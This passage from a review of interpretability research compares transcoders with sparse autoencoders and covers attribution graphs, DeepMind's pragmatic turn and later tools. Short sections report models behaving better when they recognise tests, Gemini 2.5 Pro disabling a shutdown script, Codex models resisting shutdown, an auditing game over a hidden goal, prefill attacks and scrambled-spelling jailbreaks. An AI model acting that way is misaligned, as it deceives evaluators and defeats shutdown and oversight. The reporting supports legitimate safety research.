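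Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose made a stronger claim in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (January 2025). They trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders on the MLP layers of four small models, with the same data and the same number of active latents. A language model wrote a description of each latent from 40 examples, then used it to judge which of 100 new passages would activate the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers also measured how much the small model's prediction loss rose when they replaced the layer's output with the reconstruction.

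"Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability" introduced the skip transcoder, a variant that adds a linear function of the layer's input to the transcoder's output. The table compares the skip transcoder with a sparse autoencoder when 32 latents are active at a time.

| Model | Correct judgements, autoencoder | Correct judgements, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, autoencoder | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
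|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder did best on both measures in every model. On Pythia 160M, the plain transcoder's latents were easier to describe than the autoencoder's, with a score of 78.7%, but it raised the loss by 1.23%. With 64 active latents, it raised the loss by 1.46%, compared with 0.79% for the autoencoder. The skip transcoder's improvement in accuracy therefore came from its added linear function, which is not sparse and has no labelled parts, so the lower loss doesn't mean that the latents explain more of the layer. Paulo and colleagues left studying this function to future work.

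Given Heap and colleagues' results with random models, transcoders' lead of 4 to 11 points in readability is only weak evidence that they come closer to the model's real computation. It does show that their latents are easier to describe. In other tests, probes built on a few latents worked about as well with transcoders as with autoencoders, and feature absorption was about as common in both, though the absorption results were noisy. Paulo and colleagues explained that transcoders "merely change the objective" and so can't be expected to cure problems in how such networks learn. They still advised researchers to switch from autoencoders trained on MLP outputs to transcoders.

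### A stand-in for the whole model

In March 2025, the same month as DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic published two papers based on transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a method for explaining a model's individual answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model.

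A model often strengthens the same idea over several layers. If every layer has its own transcoder, the idea appears as a long chain of nearly identical latents. For a prompt that asked the model to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents. They avoided this with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the reconstructed MLP output of that layer and all later ones. This collapsed the seven steps into latents in the first layer.

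The loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers and a sparsity penalty. For each latent, the penalty is

λ × tanh(c × length × strength)

where "length" is the combined length of the latent's decoder vectors and c is a constant. Bricken and colleagues' penalty doubles when a latent's strength doubles. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the new penalty barely changes for a latent that is already strong. For example, tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(4) is 0.999. This comes closer to counting the active latents, and should cause less of the shrinkage that Bereska and Gavves described. Including the length serves the same purpose as Bricken and colleagues' rule that fixed it at 1.

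The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, about 235 of them active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues used up to 10 million latents and got the error down to 11.5%.

Cross-layer transcoders are large because each latent needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it can affect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, calculated that the number of parameters grows with L² + 3L, where L is the number of layers. With 17 layers, a cross-layer transcoder has five times as many parameters as separate transcoders with the same number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. They found that cross-layer transcoders still did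 at least as well as separate transcoders for the same amount of computation, because they needed fewer latents.

Replacing every MLP in the original model with the cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction produces a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which were limited to those the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out confident predictions probably made the test harder, while leaving out wrong ones probably made it easier. Small errors in one layer also distort the input to the next, so they accumulate.

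The stand-in model disagrees with the original half the time, so it is an unreliable basis for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the factors by which it rescales activations, and hold both fixed. At each layer and token, they then add the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction as an error term.

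The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the latents are good. Even a cross-layer transcoder that always returned zero would match, because the error terms would supply the whole MLP output. Better tests of the latents are how much of the answer passes through them and whether changing them has the same effect in the original model.

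### Drawing and pruning the graph

With attention and rescaling held fixed, every direct effect of one latent on another is linear. An attribution graph shows these effects for a single prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active latents, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. The weight of the edge from one latent to another is

edge weight = strength of the first latent × weight of the connection

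The connection includes the direct route through the running total and any routes through the frozen attention heads. A latent's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold. If those edges are 3, 1 and −0.5, the input is 3.5, and the first edge accounts for most of it. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches an error term can't be traced further back.

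About a hundred latents are active per token, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths. Suppose latent A has an edge to the output with weight 3, and latent B has one with weight −1. They ignore the signs and scale the weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. If 80% of A's input comes from the word "Dallas" and 20% from an error term, then "Dallas" has an influence of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 through A, and the error term has 0.15. The algorithm adds up each node's influence over all paths and keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total.

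Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. It can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers label the latents and group similar ones by hand. The published diagrams show these groups. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked well enough for all the cases they wanted to illustrate.

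The same calculation also measures how complete a graph is, because influence that can't be traced back to the prompt's words must come from error terms. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence back to the words with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with separate transcoders. By a more generous measure, which gives credit for partial explanations, the two were almost equal, at 80% and 78%.

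### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it may have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph, latents for Dallas contributed to latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" contributed to a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes led to latents that promote "Austin". Another route went from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

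The graph describes the stand-in model, not Haiku, so the researchers tested it by changing latents in Haiku. They set each group of latents to a negative multiple of its original strength and looked at how the other groups changed. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but left the group that promotes capitals largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals made Haiku continue with something that wasn't a capital.

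The most convincing test used a second prompt that replaced Dallas with Oakland. Its graph had the same form, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised Austin as the right continuation, changing the state should not have led it to the new state's capital. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but needed a stronger intervention.

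These experiments push latents to negative values, which never occur when a model runs normally, so they put Haiku in a state it would not otherwise be in. Lindsey and colleagues also held each intervention in place up to a chosen layer, so effects on latents before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore gave the most weight to changes in Haiku's answers.

Haiku's method of rhyming was harder to predict than its use of Texas as an intermediate step. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Replacing the two latents with one for "green" changed the final word, but only when this was done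 at the line break. The researchers found latents for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined.

The comparisons with linear probes hadn't tested this kind of discovery. Nobody would have trained a probe to detect a planned rhyme at the line break unless they already suspected it was there. Researchers could now use a probe to look for such plans, but the idea of where to look came from the graph.

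### Prompts on which the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues reported "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They described their published examples as success cases and undoubtedly a biased sample. Even in these cases, the explanation covers only a small part of what happens in the model.

Freezing the attention patterns causes many of the failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the answer, but not why the model looked back at that word, which is the interesting part. The model is using the same circuit for repeated text that Rai and colleagues illustrate with their "Mr Dursley" example. Older methods could explain that circuit, and Ameisen and colleagues accepted that their own method might be "a kind of regression" in this case.

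Attribution graphs fail in the same way on multiple-choice questions. When Haiku picks the right year for the end of the Second World War from three options, the graph traces its answer, "B", back to the "B" in the list, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers investigated further and found three latents that seemed to fire on correct answers. Interventions showed that these latents mattered, but the researchers could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

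In other cases, most of the nodes are error terms. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Such text was probably rare in the transcoder's training data. This difficulty with unusual text is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who want to get past a model's safeguards often use it.

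Graphs also leave out latents that are off, and sometimes those are the explanation. Haiku has latents that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and latents for familiar people and topics suppress them. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" latents stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant latents by comparing prompts about a real person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. This works only when the researcher already has some idea of what to compare.

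An attribution graph covers one prompt, whereas the original hope for a list of features was to learn what a model would do on any prompt. The fixed connections between latents seem to offer a way to do this, but Ameisen and colleagues ran into the problem that Nanda had noted in 2024, strong connections between latents that never fire together. They reduced this interference by multiplying the connection from latent i to latent j by

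average(aᵢ × aⱼ) / average(aⱼ)

where a is a latent's strength. If the two never fire together, the result is zero. After this correction, many more of the connections of a latent that promotes the names of games made sense. Unfortunately, a latent that reliably switches another one off never fires together with it either, so the correction removes some real connections too. Ameisen and colleagues found most connections that hold across prompts hard to understand. Arithmetic was an exception, because they could check every latent on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

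Researchers mislabelled latents even when studying addition. One latent fired when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but from ordinary text examples they first thought it meant that the sum ended in 5. They could correct the label because they could test every sum. Labels for latents involved in refusal can't be checked as thoroughly, because nobody can list every way of refusing a request.

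### Whether the stand-in works like the original

A replacement model can produce the same activations as the original model by a different method. Cross-layer transcoders make this more likely in one respect. In the graph from separate transcoders for each layer, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it occurs in the original model, the cross-layer graph is easier to read because it omits part of the model's computation.

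Ameisen and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first checked whether the graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another predicted the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. They then made the same change in the original model and in the corrected stand-in. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and larger cross-layer transcoders were, if anything, slightly less faithful.

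The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which latents matter and to their effects over a few layers, but a poor guide to exact effect sizes or to effects many layers away. The published interventions don't test the graphs at that level of detail, because they usually change whole groups of latents at whichever layer has the largest effect and check whether the result goes in the expected direction.

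The March papers did include simpler baselines, mainly graphs built from ordinary neurons with weak activations set to zero. Cross-layer transcoders did better than separate transcoders on all the measures of reconstruction and readability, and both did much better than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues still thought that graphs made of raw neurons would yield plenty of interesting insights. These comparisons are all between ways of building a graph, so they don't measure how much a graph adds to what a researcher could learn from activation patching or careful testing of the model's behaviour.

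### Tools, later uses and criticism

Other researchers can now build attribution graphs without writing the software themselves. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* describes circuit-tracer, an open-source library that computes a graph, displays it in the interface from the Anthropic papers and lets users check it by changing latents. The library requires trained transcoders, so users have to train their own for any model that doesn't already have them.

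*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) extends Dunefsky and colleagues' version of the method beyond language to models of individual cells. It describes transcoders as a variant of sparse autoencoders that extracts "input-invariant features". This overstates the invariance, because only the connections between latents are the same for every input.

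Cross-layer transcoders have had fewer uses. Barez and colleagues name three: a study of how models compare numbers, an open-source extension of the method, and an analysis of how models represent several languages. They say applications are still limited because the transcoders are hard to train at scale and the resulting circuits are hard to use in practice.

Their main criticism is that the published accuracy figures may not carry over to other models and tasks. The 50% agreement comes from the 18-layer model, on short texts like its training data, and counts only the most likely token. They report that accuracy is higher on factual recall and grammar than on complex reasoning or arithmetic, where a sparse sum of latents may be a worse approximation. If so, the Dallas prompt is a relatively easy case. They advise researchers to check accuracy on their own model and task before relying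 on a circuit. The open questions they list include how sensitive the circuits are to the transcoder's training data, and whether any test can reliably detect an explanation that doesn't match the model.

Attention is also on that list. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested explaining a head's attention through pairs of latents, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to, with each pair increasing or decreasing the attention. But if each token has a hundred active latents, two tokens have 10,000 pairs, and many heads may contribute to the same behaviour. Another approach is to train sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention heads. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which some of the resulting latents matched the behaviour of the heads that continue repeated text. This approach helps describe what the heads output, but it doesn't explain why they attend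 to particular tokens.

### How far transcoders were a break with sparse autoencoders

Researchers first proposed transcoders in 2023 and early 2024 as a variation on sparse autoencoders. Both methods rely on the superposition hypothesis and a sparsity penalty, so anyone who had learned how sparse autoencoders work from the 2024 reviews already knew most of what she needed to understand transcoders. Transcoders look like a new start mainly because they became prominent just as sparse autoencoders lost favour.

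Transcoders also share several faults with sparse autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that fired on all of them. None did, because each latent covered only some of the contexts in which the word could come next. Larger cross-layer transcoders had more specialised latents, while smaller ones captured less of the model's computation. Leask and colleagues had found the same trade-off in sparse autoencoders. Grouping latents by hand works around the problem for a single prompt, but it is laborious and makes it harder to tell whether the same mechanism operates on other prompts.

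Feature absorption also remains, and it can break a path in the graph. If a latent for "Texas" stays off because a more specific one has taken its place, a researcher may conclude that the model skipped a step. Error terms are the reconstruction error that Engels and colleagues studied in autoencoders, which the graphs show but don't explain.

Transcoders mainly changed how researchers use latents, by letting them calculate how one latent contributes to another and then test the result in the original model. This supports the reviewers' view that latents could serve as the parts of circuits, but the autoencoders the reviewers wanted to scale up were not the best source of those parts. The newer method also still explains attention worst, although the *Primer* and Rai and colleagues had treated attention as central to circuits.

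## What researchers used sparse autoencoders for after March 2025

Research with sparse autoencoders continued after DeepMind deprioritised it. In August 2025, Potts described "an awkward time" for interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Success stories were multiplying, yet researchers had grown used to scepticism and outright dismissal. Sparse autoencoders were both credited with successes and met with scepticism, and a group at Cornell and Berkeley tried to explain why.

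### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, pointed out that AxBench and the MIT probing study both started from a concept somebody had already chosen. Where sparse autoencoders had done well, the researcher started with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and wanted a concept as the answer. Peng and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. A concept counts as unknown here if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer. For example, she may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

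Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses from a large set of texts, such as headlines with engagement data. The researchers turn each headline into an embedding, a single vector that summarises the text, and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. They then pick the latents that best predict engagement and have a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protests get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly, using topic models and picking entries from the raw embeddings, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Sparse autoencoders have therefore beaten simpler methods in a direct comparison on at least one task.

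Peng and colleagues explained why a flawed latent does less harm when researchers use it only to find a hypothesis. If 100 of 1,000 headlines are about protests and the "protest" latent fires on only 60 of them, a detector built on that latent misses 40. A researcher who only wants a hypothesis can take the latent's label, have a language model mark all 1,000 headlines for protests, and test whether those marks predict clicks. This test doesn't use the latent, so the latent's mistakes don't affect the result.

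Researchers can use this check to rule out false leads, but not to find hypotheses they missed. If the latent had fired on only five of the protest headlines, its link with clicks might have been too weak to notice, leaving no hypothesis to test. An incomplete list of good hypotheses is still useful to a social scientist, but omissions are a bigger concern for someone looking for dangerous behaviour in a model.

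The headline study's findings are also about headlines and their readers. They don't show that the embedding model uses the latents as features, so they provide little support for the claim in Bereska and Gavves's review that sparse autoencoders uncover true features. The other main example in *Position*, the discovery that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, does concern a model's internals. Researchers made it using cross-layer transcoders, which Peng and colleagues count as close relatives of sparse autoencoders.

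Tjuatja and Neubig used sparse autoencoder latents to compare two sizes of the open model OLMo 2, and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Movva and colleagues looked for what predicts which of two chat model answers people choose, because developers train models on these choices. People chose toxic answers surprisingly often and tended to reject answers that stressed environmental sustainability. Other researchers trained sparse autoencoders on models of proteins and found latents that predict properties such as stability under heat. In December 2025, Nanda himself co-authored a toolkit for analysing data with sparse autoencoders.

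Peng and colleagues work at universities and have no product to defend, but the same five people developed the hypothesis-generation method, so one of their two main examples is their own. They have also become less categorical. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), a paper from October, cites their article under its earlier title, in which they advised using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, "not to act on known concepts". They dropped that phrase from the title of the version published at the 2026 ICML conference. That version mentions increasingly positive results on known concepts, especially when cost matters, including Arad and colleagues' work on steering.

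### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up on reverse-engineering networks completely, which Bereska and Gavves had presented as the goal of the field. It now wanted to work directly on problems that affect whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) turns out well.

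The team gave two reasons. Models had become more interesting to study, because they now sometimes notice that they are being tested or cheat on their tasks, and progress towards full reverse engineering had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still left a large reconstruction error that showed "no signs of going away", and networks still compensated when researchers disabled one of their parts. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on models that reason at length and use tools.

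The team's main recommendation was to measure progress with proxy tasks. A project begins with what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Researchers cannot experiment on future models, so they choose a task on current ones that tracks the goal. A proxy is good if success on it would convince them that they had come closer to the goal. A bad proxy can badly mislead them. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on some benchmarks but miss any strategic deception.

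The team's leading example was Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey, who had led Anthropic's work on the "biology" of Haiku, and his team made a steering vector for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate then rose to about 8%.

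The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. Nanda's team wrote that in 2024 it would have expected sparse autoencoders to make this kind of steering easier. The 8% figure needs careful interpretation, because a vector for test awareness might also carry something related to misbehaviour. Nanda's team didn't think this had happened, but noted that several other vectors stopped the model from talking about tests without making it attempt blackmail. The result depends on which vector the auditors use.

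### What the team said about its own work on sparse autoencoders

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 designing autoencoders with a lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and later called this a significant tactical mistake. Eliminating the error would have been wonderful but was never realistic, and the team could not say how low it had to be before an autoencoder became useful for any particular purpose. The team learned far more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests. Rai and colleagues had suggested that a lower reconstruction loss was a sign of a more faithful explanation, and a newcomer who relied on this would have made the same mistake.

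The team reached an overall conclusion similar to that of Peng and colleagues. It called sparse autoencoders "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but advised anyone who already knows what they want to study to build a dataset for it instead. The discoveries it cited include latents that track whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. Turning these up or down could make a model invent an answer or refuse a simple question it could have answered. The team expected the same lessons to apply to transcoders, which in its experience have similar strengths and weaknesses.

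The team advised other researchers to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate. It had followed this advice when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that the model was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and the team ended the investigation without examining any activations. Researchers elsewhere later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

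The team thought elaborate tools were still worth using once built, and that attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders.

### Sparse autoencoders in audits

Discovery matters most for safety in auditing, since an auditor often doesn't know what is wrong with a model. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other researchers to find it. Nanda's team counted extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. However, the auditors had a dataset that included some of the documents used to implant the goal, and these were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated way of searching the data. Nanda's team admired the work but was very unsure that the approach would succeed on a model that had developed a hidden goal by itself.

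Simpler methods are competitive here too. The team reported that the best way to get a model to reveal secret knowledge was a prefill attack, in which the researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This requires no access to activations. For Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the team looked for odd behaviour by examining transcripts from the model's training. They found some awareness of being tested and signs of frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading".

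Detecting personal information, such as names and addresses, is a partial exception to the pattern of early 2025. Nguyen and colleagues found that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders seemed to do better than the alternatives at this task, but Nanda's team noted that these classifiers did worse when the data was only in English.

### Objections from those who want full understanding

The most common objection to the pragmatic approach was that it would steer people away from fundamental discoveries. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can predict the use of a major breakthrough in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only projects that would produce useful results within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, and that incremental work can greatly reduce the risks of AI. Their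 underlying disagreement was about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If partial measures can't work, a field that pursues only those measures has given up on solving the problem, even if it looks productive.

Nanda's team had anticipated the objection and conceded that it "might be true". Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research the field needs. They argued that most interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so the next person to join will probably contribute more by being pragmatic. This argument depends on how researchers spend their time, and the team admitted it was hard to tell whether too many of them were working on full reverse engineering.

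David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, answered the post at a NeurIPS workshop. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares pragmatic interpretability to spectacle-making in Venice around 1600, which was enormously useful. Galileo then used the same glass to make a telescope, pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because it gives scientists a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart. A reader objected that Galileo did have a purpose, since he hoped to shed light on the great debates of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected example is easier to reconcile with DeepMind's advice that researchers can follow their curiosity for about two weeks before they look for a way to test what they have found. It still counts against any rule that a research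 question must have a practical use.

Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, gave the fullest defence of reverse engineering on 5 December in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing in a personal capacity. He compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and reverse engineering to using a proper debugger, which often helps programmers discover wrong assumptions they didn't realise they were making. He also argued that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future AI may be very different from current models.

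Gao disagreed that ambitious work lacks good measures of progress. One test is to write an explanation of when each feature is active, replace the model's real activations with values simulated from the explanations, and see whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests of this sort. Gao took this to mean that the field has plenty of room to improve and should value rigour more. The result also supports DeepMind's judgement that complete understanding is a long way off.

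As evidence of progress, he cited OpenAI's work on training new models with much simpler circuits. In 2022, researchers had used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain how a small model completes the sentence about John and Mary. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it left out the MLP layers. Gao and his colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they trained their models from scratch to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model. He thought the method could be extended to existing models, which would make the comparison fairer. He considered Anthropic's circuit tracing another ambitious approach, one that gives up some rigour to work on commercial models.

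One commenter replying to Gao questioned whether full understanding is possible even in principle, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question about the model with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in it overturns the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the result ambitious if researchers settle for good but fallible arguments instead. Another commenter defended Gao by pointing to a limit on pragmatic methods. When developers use a signal of bad behaviour to correct a model, they also reward the model for hiding the signal. A deeper understanding might let them fix the cause instead, and might be harder for the model to evade.

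### Gemma Scope 2 and the interests of companies

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after its post, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a large collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders. It covers all five sizes of the open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total, about 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has.

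Gemma Scope 2 addresses some of the faults that researchers had found in the first Gemma Scope. Smith and colleagues had suspected that a lack of chat data was holding back their probes. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every autoencoder trained on a base model now comes with a version fine-tuned for the matching chat model. The team also used a version of Matryoshka training to reduce feature absorption. The release includes transcoders for every layer, and the team recommends those with skip connections for attribution graphs. It includes cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest model sizes, although, according to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, the team hoped researchers would study circuits that span several layers, and through them more complex and potentially harmful behaviour.

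In its official announcement, Google compares the tools to a microscope for seeing what models are "thinking about", and hopes they will speed up the development of defences against jailbreaks and invented facts. The team was more reserved in its own post, reminding readers that it had deprioritised basic research on such tools but hoped they would still be useful to others. Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, on finding secrets that a model knows and on training safer models. This is good evidence that researchers use sparse autoencoders when they are free and ready to download. The announcement doesn't compare them with simpler methods, so it doesn't show how much they added to each project.

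Google also has a commercial interest in making its models attractive to researchers. In its December post, the team denied that it had turned to practical problems to prove its worth to Google.

Goodfire has a more direct interest, because its business is interpretability. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that sparse autoencoders have shown that models encode many concepts people can understand, and that methods that need no labels and improve with more computation tend to win in machine learning. It also reports that the company could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. This is an impressive finding about Evo 2, but a successful probe would also show that the information is in the activations, and Goodfire doesn't discuss the comparisons in which probes did better than sparse autoencoders. The company also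 names newer methods it is developing, including one that breaks down a model's parameters instead of its activations.

### Models that answer questions about activations

Another new method competed for researchers' attention after attribution graphs. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, posted on 18 December 2025 as a reply to both Nanda's team and Gao, proposes training an AI assistant to interpret other models. In its example, the Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a few active concepts, and a decoder predicts what the model will do from those concepts alone. The decoder trains first on a large amount of web text, then on answering questions about the model in ordinary language.

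| Method | Input | What training asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A copy of the same activation |
| Transcoder | The input to a layer | The output of that layer |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | Activations | The model's behaviour, then answers to questions about it |

All three pass their information through a small number of active units. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a Predictive Concept Decoder is trained to favour latents that affect the model's behaviour over those that only help to rebuild the activation. A commenter on DeepMind's test with harmful requests had suggested a similar standard for latents. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* also gives sparsity the more modest purpose of producing concepts that people can inspect, whether or not those concepts undo superposition.

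The proposal assumes that an assistant must understand a model to predict it well enough. That may be true with unlimited data, but with less data an assistant could often predict well from superficial clues, such as the topic of the text. Testing the assistant on the effects of interventions, as the proposal also suggests, would make such shortcuts harder to use.

Other researchers have gone further and replaced the list of concepts with text. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (January 2026) gives one reason to ask models questions in natural language instead of using sparse autoencoders, which is that not all of the autoencoders' latents correspond to features that people can interpret and act on. By mid-2026, Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the demonstration of Google DeepMind's tools, listed natural language autoencoders as a new feature next to its tool for tracing circuits.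 These autoencoders use a model called a verbaliser to put an activation into words.

A verbaliser's plain-language description is much easier to read than a list of numbered latents but harder to check. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of DeepMind's position, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and that the verbaliser may invent the thoughts researchers are trying to monitor. Labels on latents can also be wrong, as with the "living room" latent, but researchers can look up when a latent fires and measure what happens when they switch it off. To check a verbaliser's description, they have to turn it into a prediction about the model's behaviour and test that.

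## How revised and later reviews recorded the change

The evidence on sparse autoencoders changed a good deal between September 2024 and the end of 2025. The 2024 reviews added little of the new evidence, even though researchers can revise reviews they have posted online. Newcomers who wanted a current account had to find a later review, and these varied widely in how much of the criticism of sparse autoencoders they included.

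### What the revisions of the 2024 reviews added

Bereska and Gavves last revised *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* in August 2024, adding a mention of Rai and colleagues' July review as concurrent work. They wrote more confidently about sparse autoencoders than in the earlier version, and the revision came out too early to cover feature absorption, the comparisons with simpler methods or attribution graphs.

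Ferrando and colleagues had less to correct, because little of their *Primer* depends on whether sparse autoencoders are useful.

Rai and colleagues' revised text cites a January 2025 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, so they can't have finished it before then. They may well have finished it before the MIT study in February and DeepMind's announcement in March. The revision doesn't mention the study, the announcement, AxBench or attribution graphs. It also leaves out transcoders, which is harder to explain, because Dunefsky and colleagues had published their transcoder paper in June 2024.

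The passage that cites Chalmers raises a problem for enumerative safety that a better autoencoder would not solve. Finding a feature for killing doesn't show whether a model supports or opposes killing people. To learn that, researchers would have to read whole propositions from the activations. Rai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A list of the text's features could include Alice, Bob, Paris and Bangkok, but it would be the same if the two had swapped cities. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt have found vectors that models use to bind each person to the right place, but this work is at an early stage.

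The revised review also gives a fuller account of the linear representation hypothesis than Bereska and Gavves did. It includes a reply by Anthropic's Chris Olah to the finding that models represent weekdays on a circle, in which he argued that a feature that needs several dimensions is still mathematically linear and that existing techniques should need only a slight change to detect it. Csordás and colleagues found an exception that is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis in recurrent networks, an older type of language model. These networks can store the items of a sequence by the length of a vector instead of its direction, so the items don't have separate directions to find. Rai and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis still needs to be confirmed or refuted, since so much research on features relies on it.

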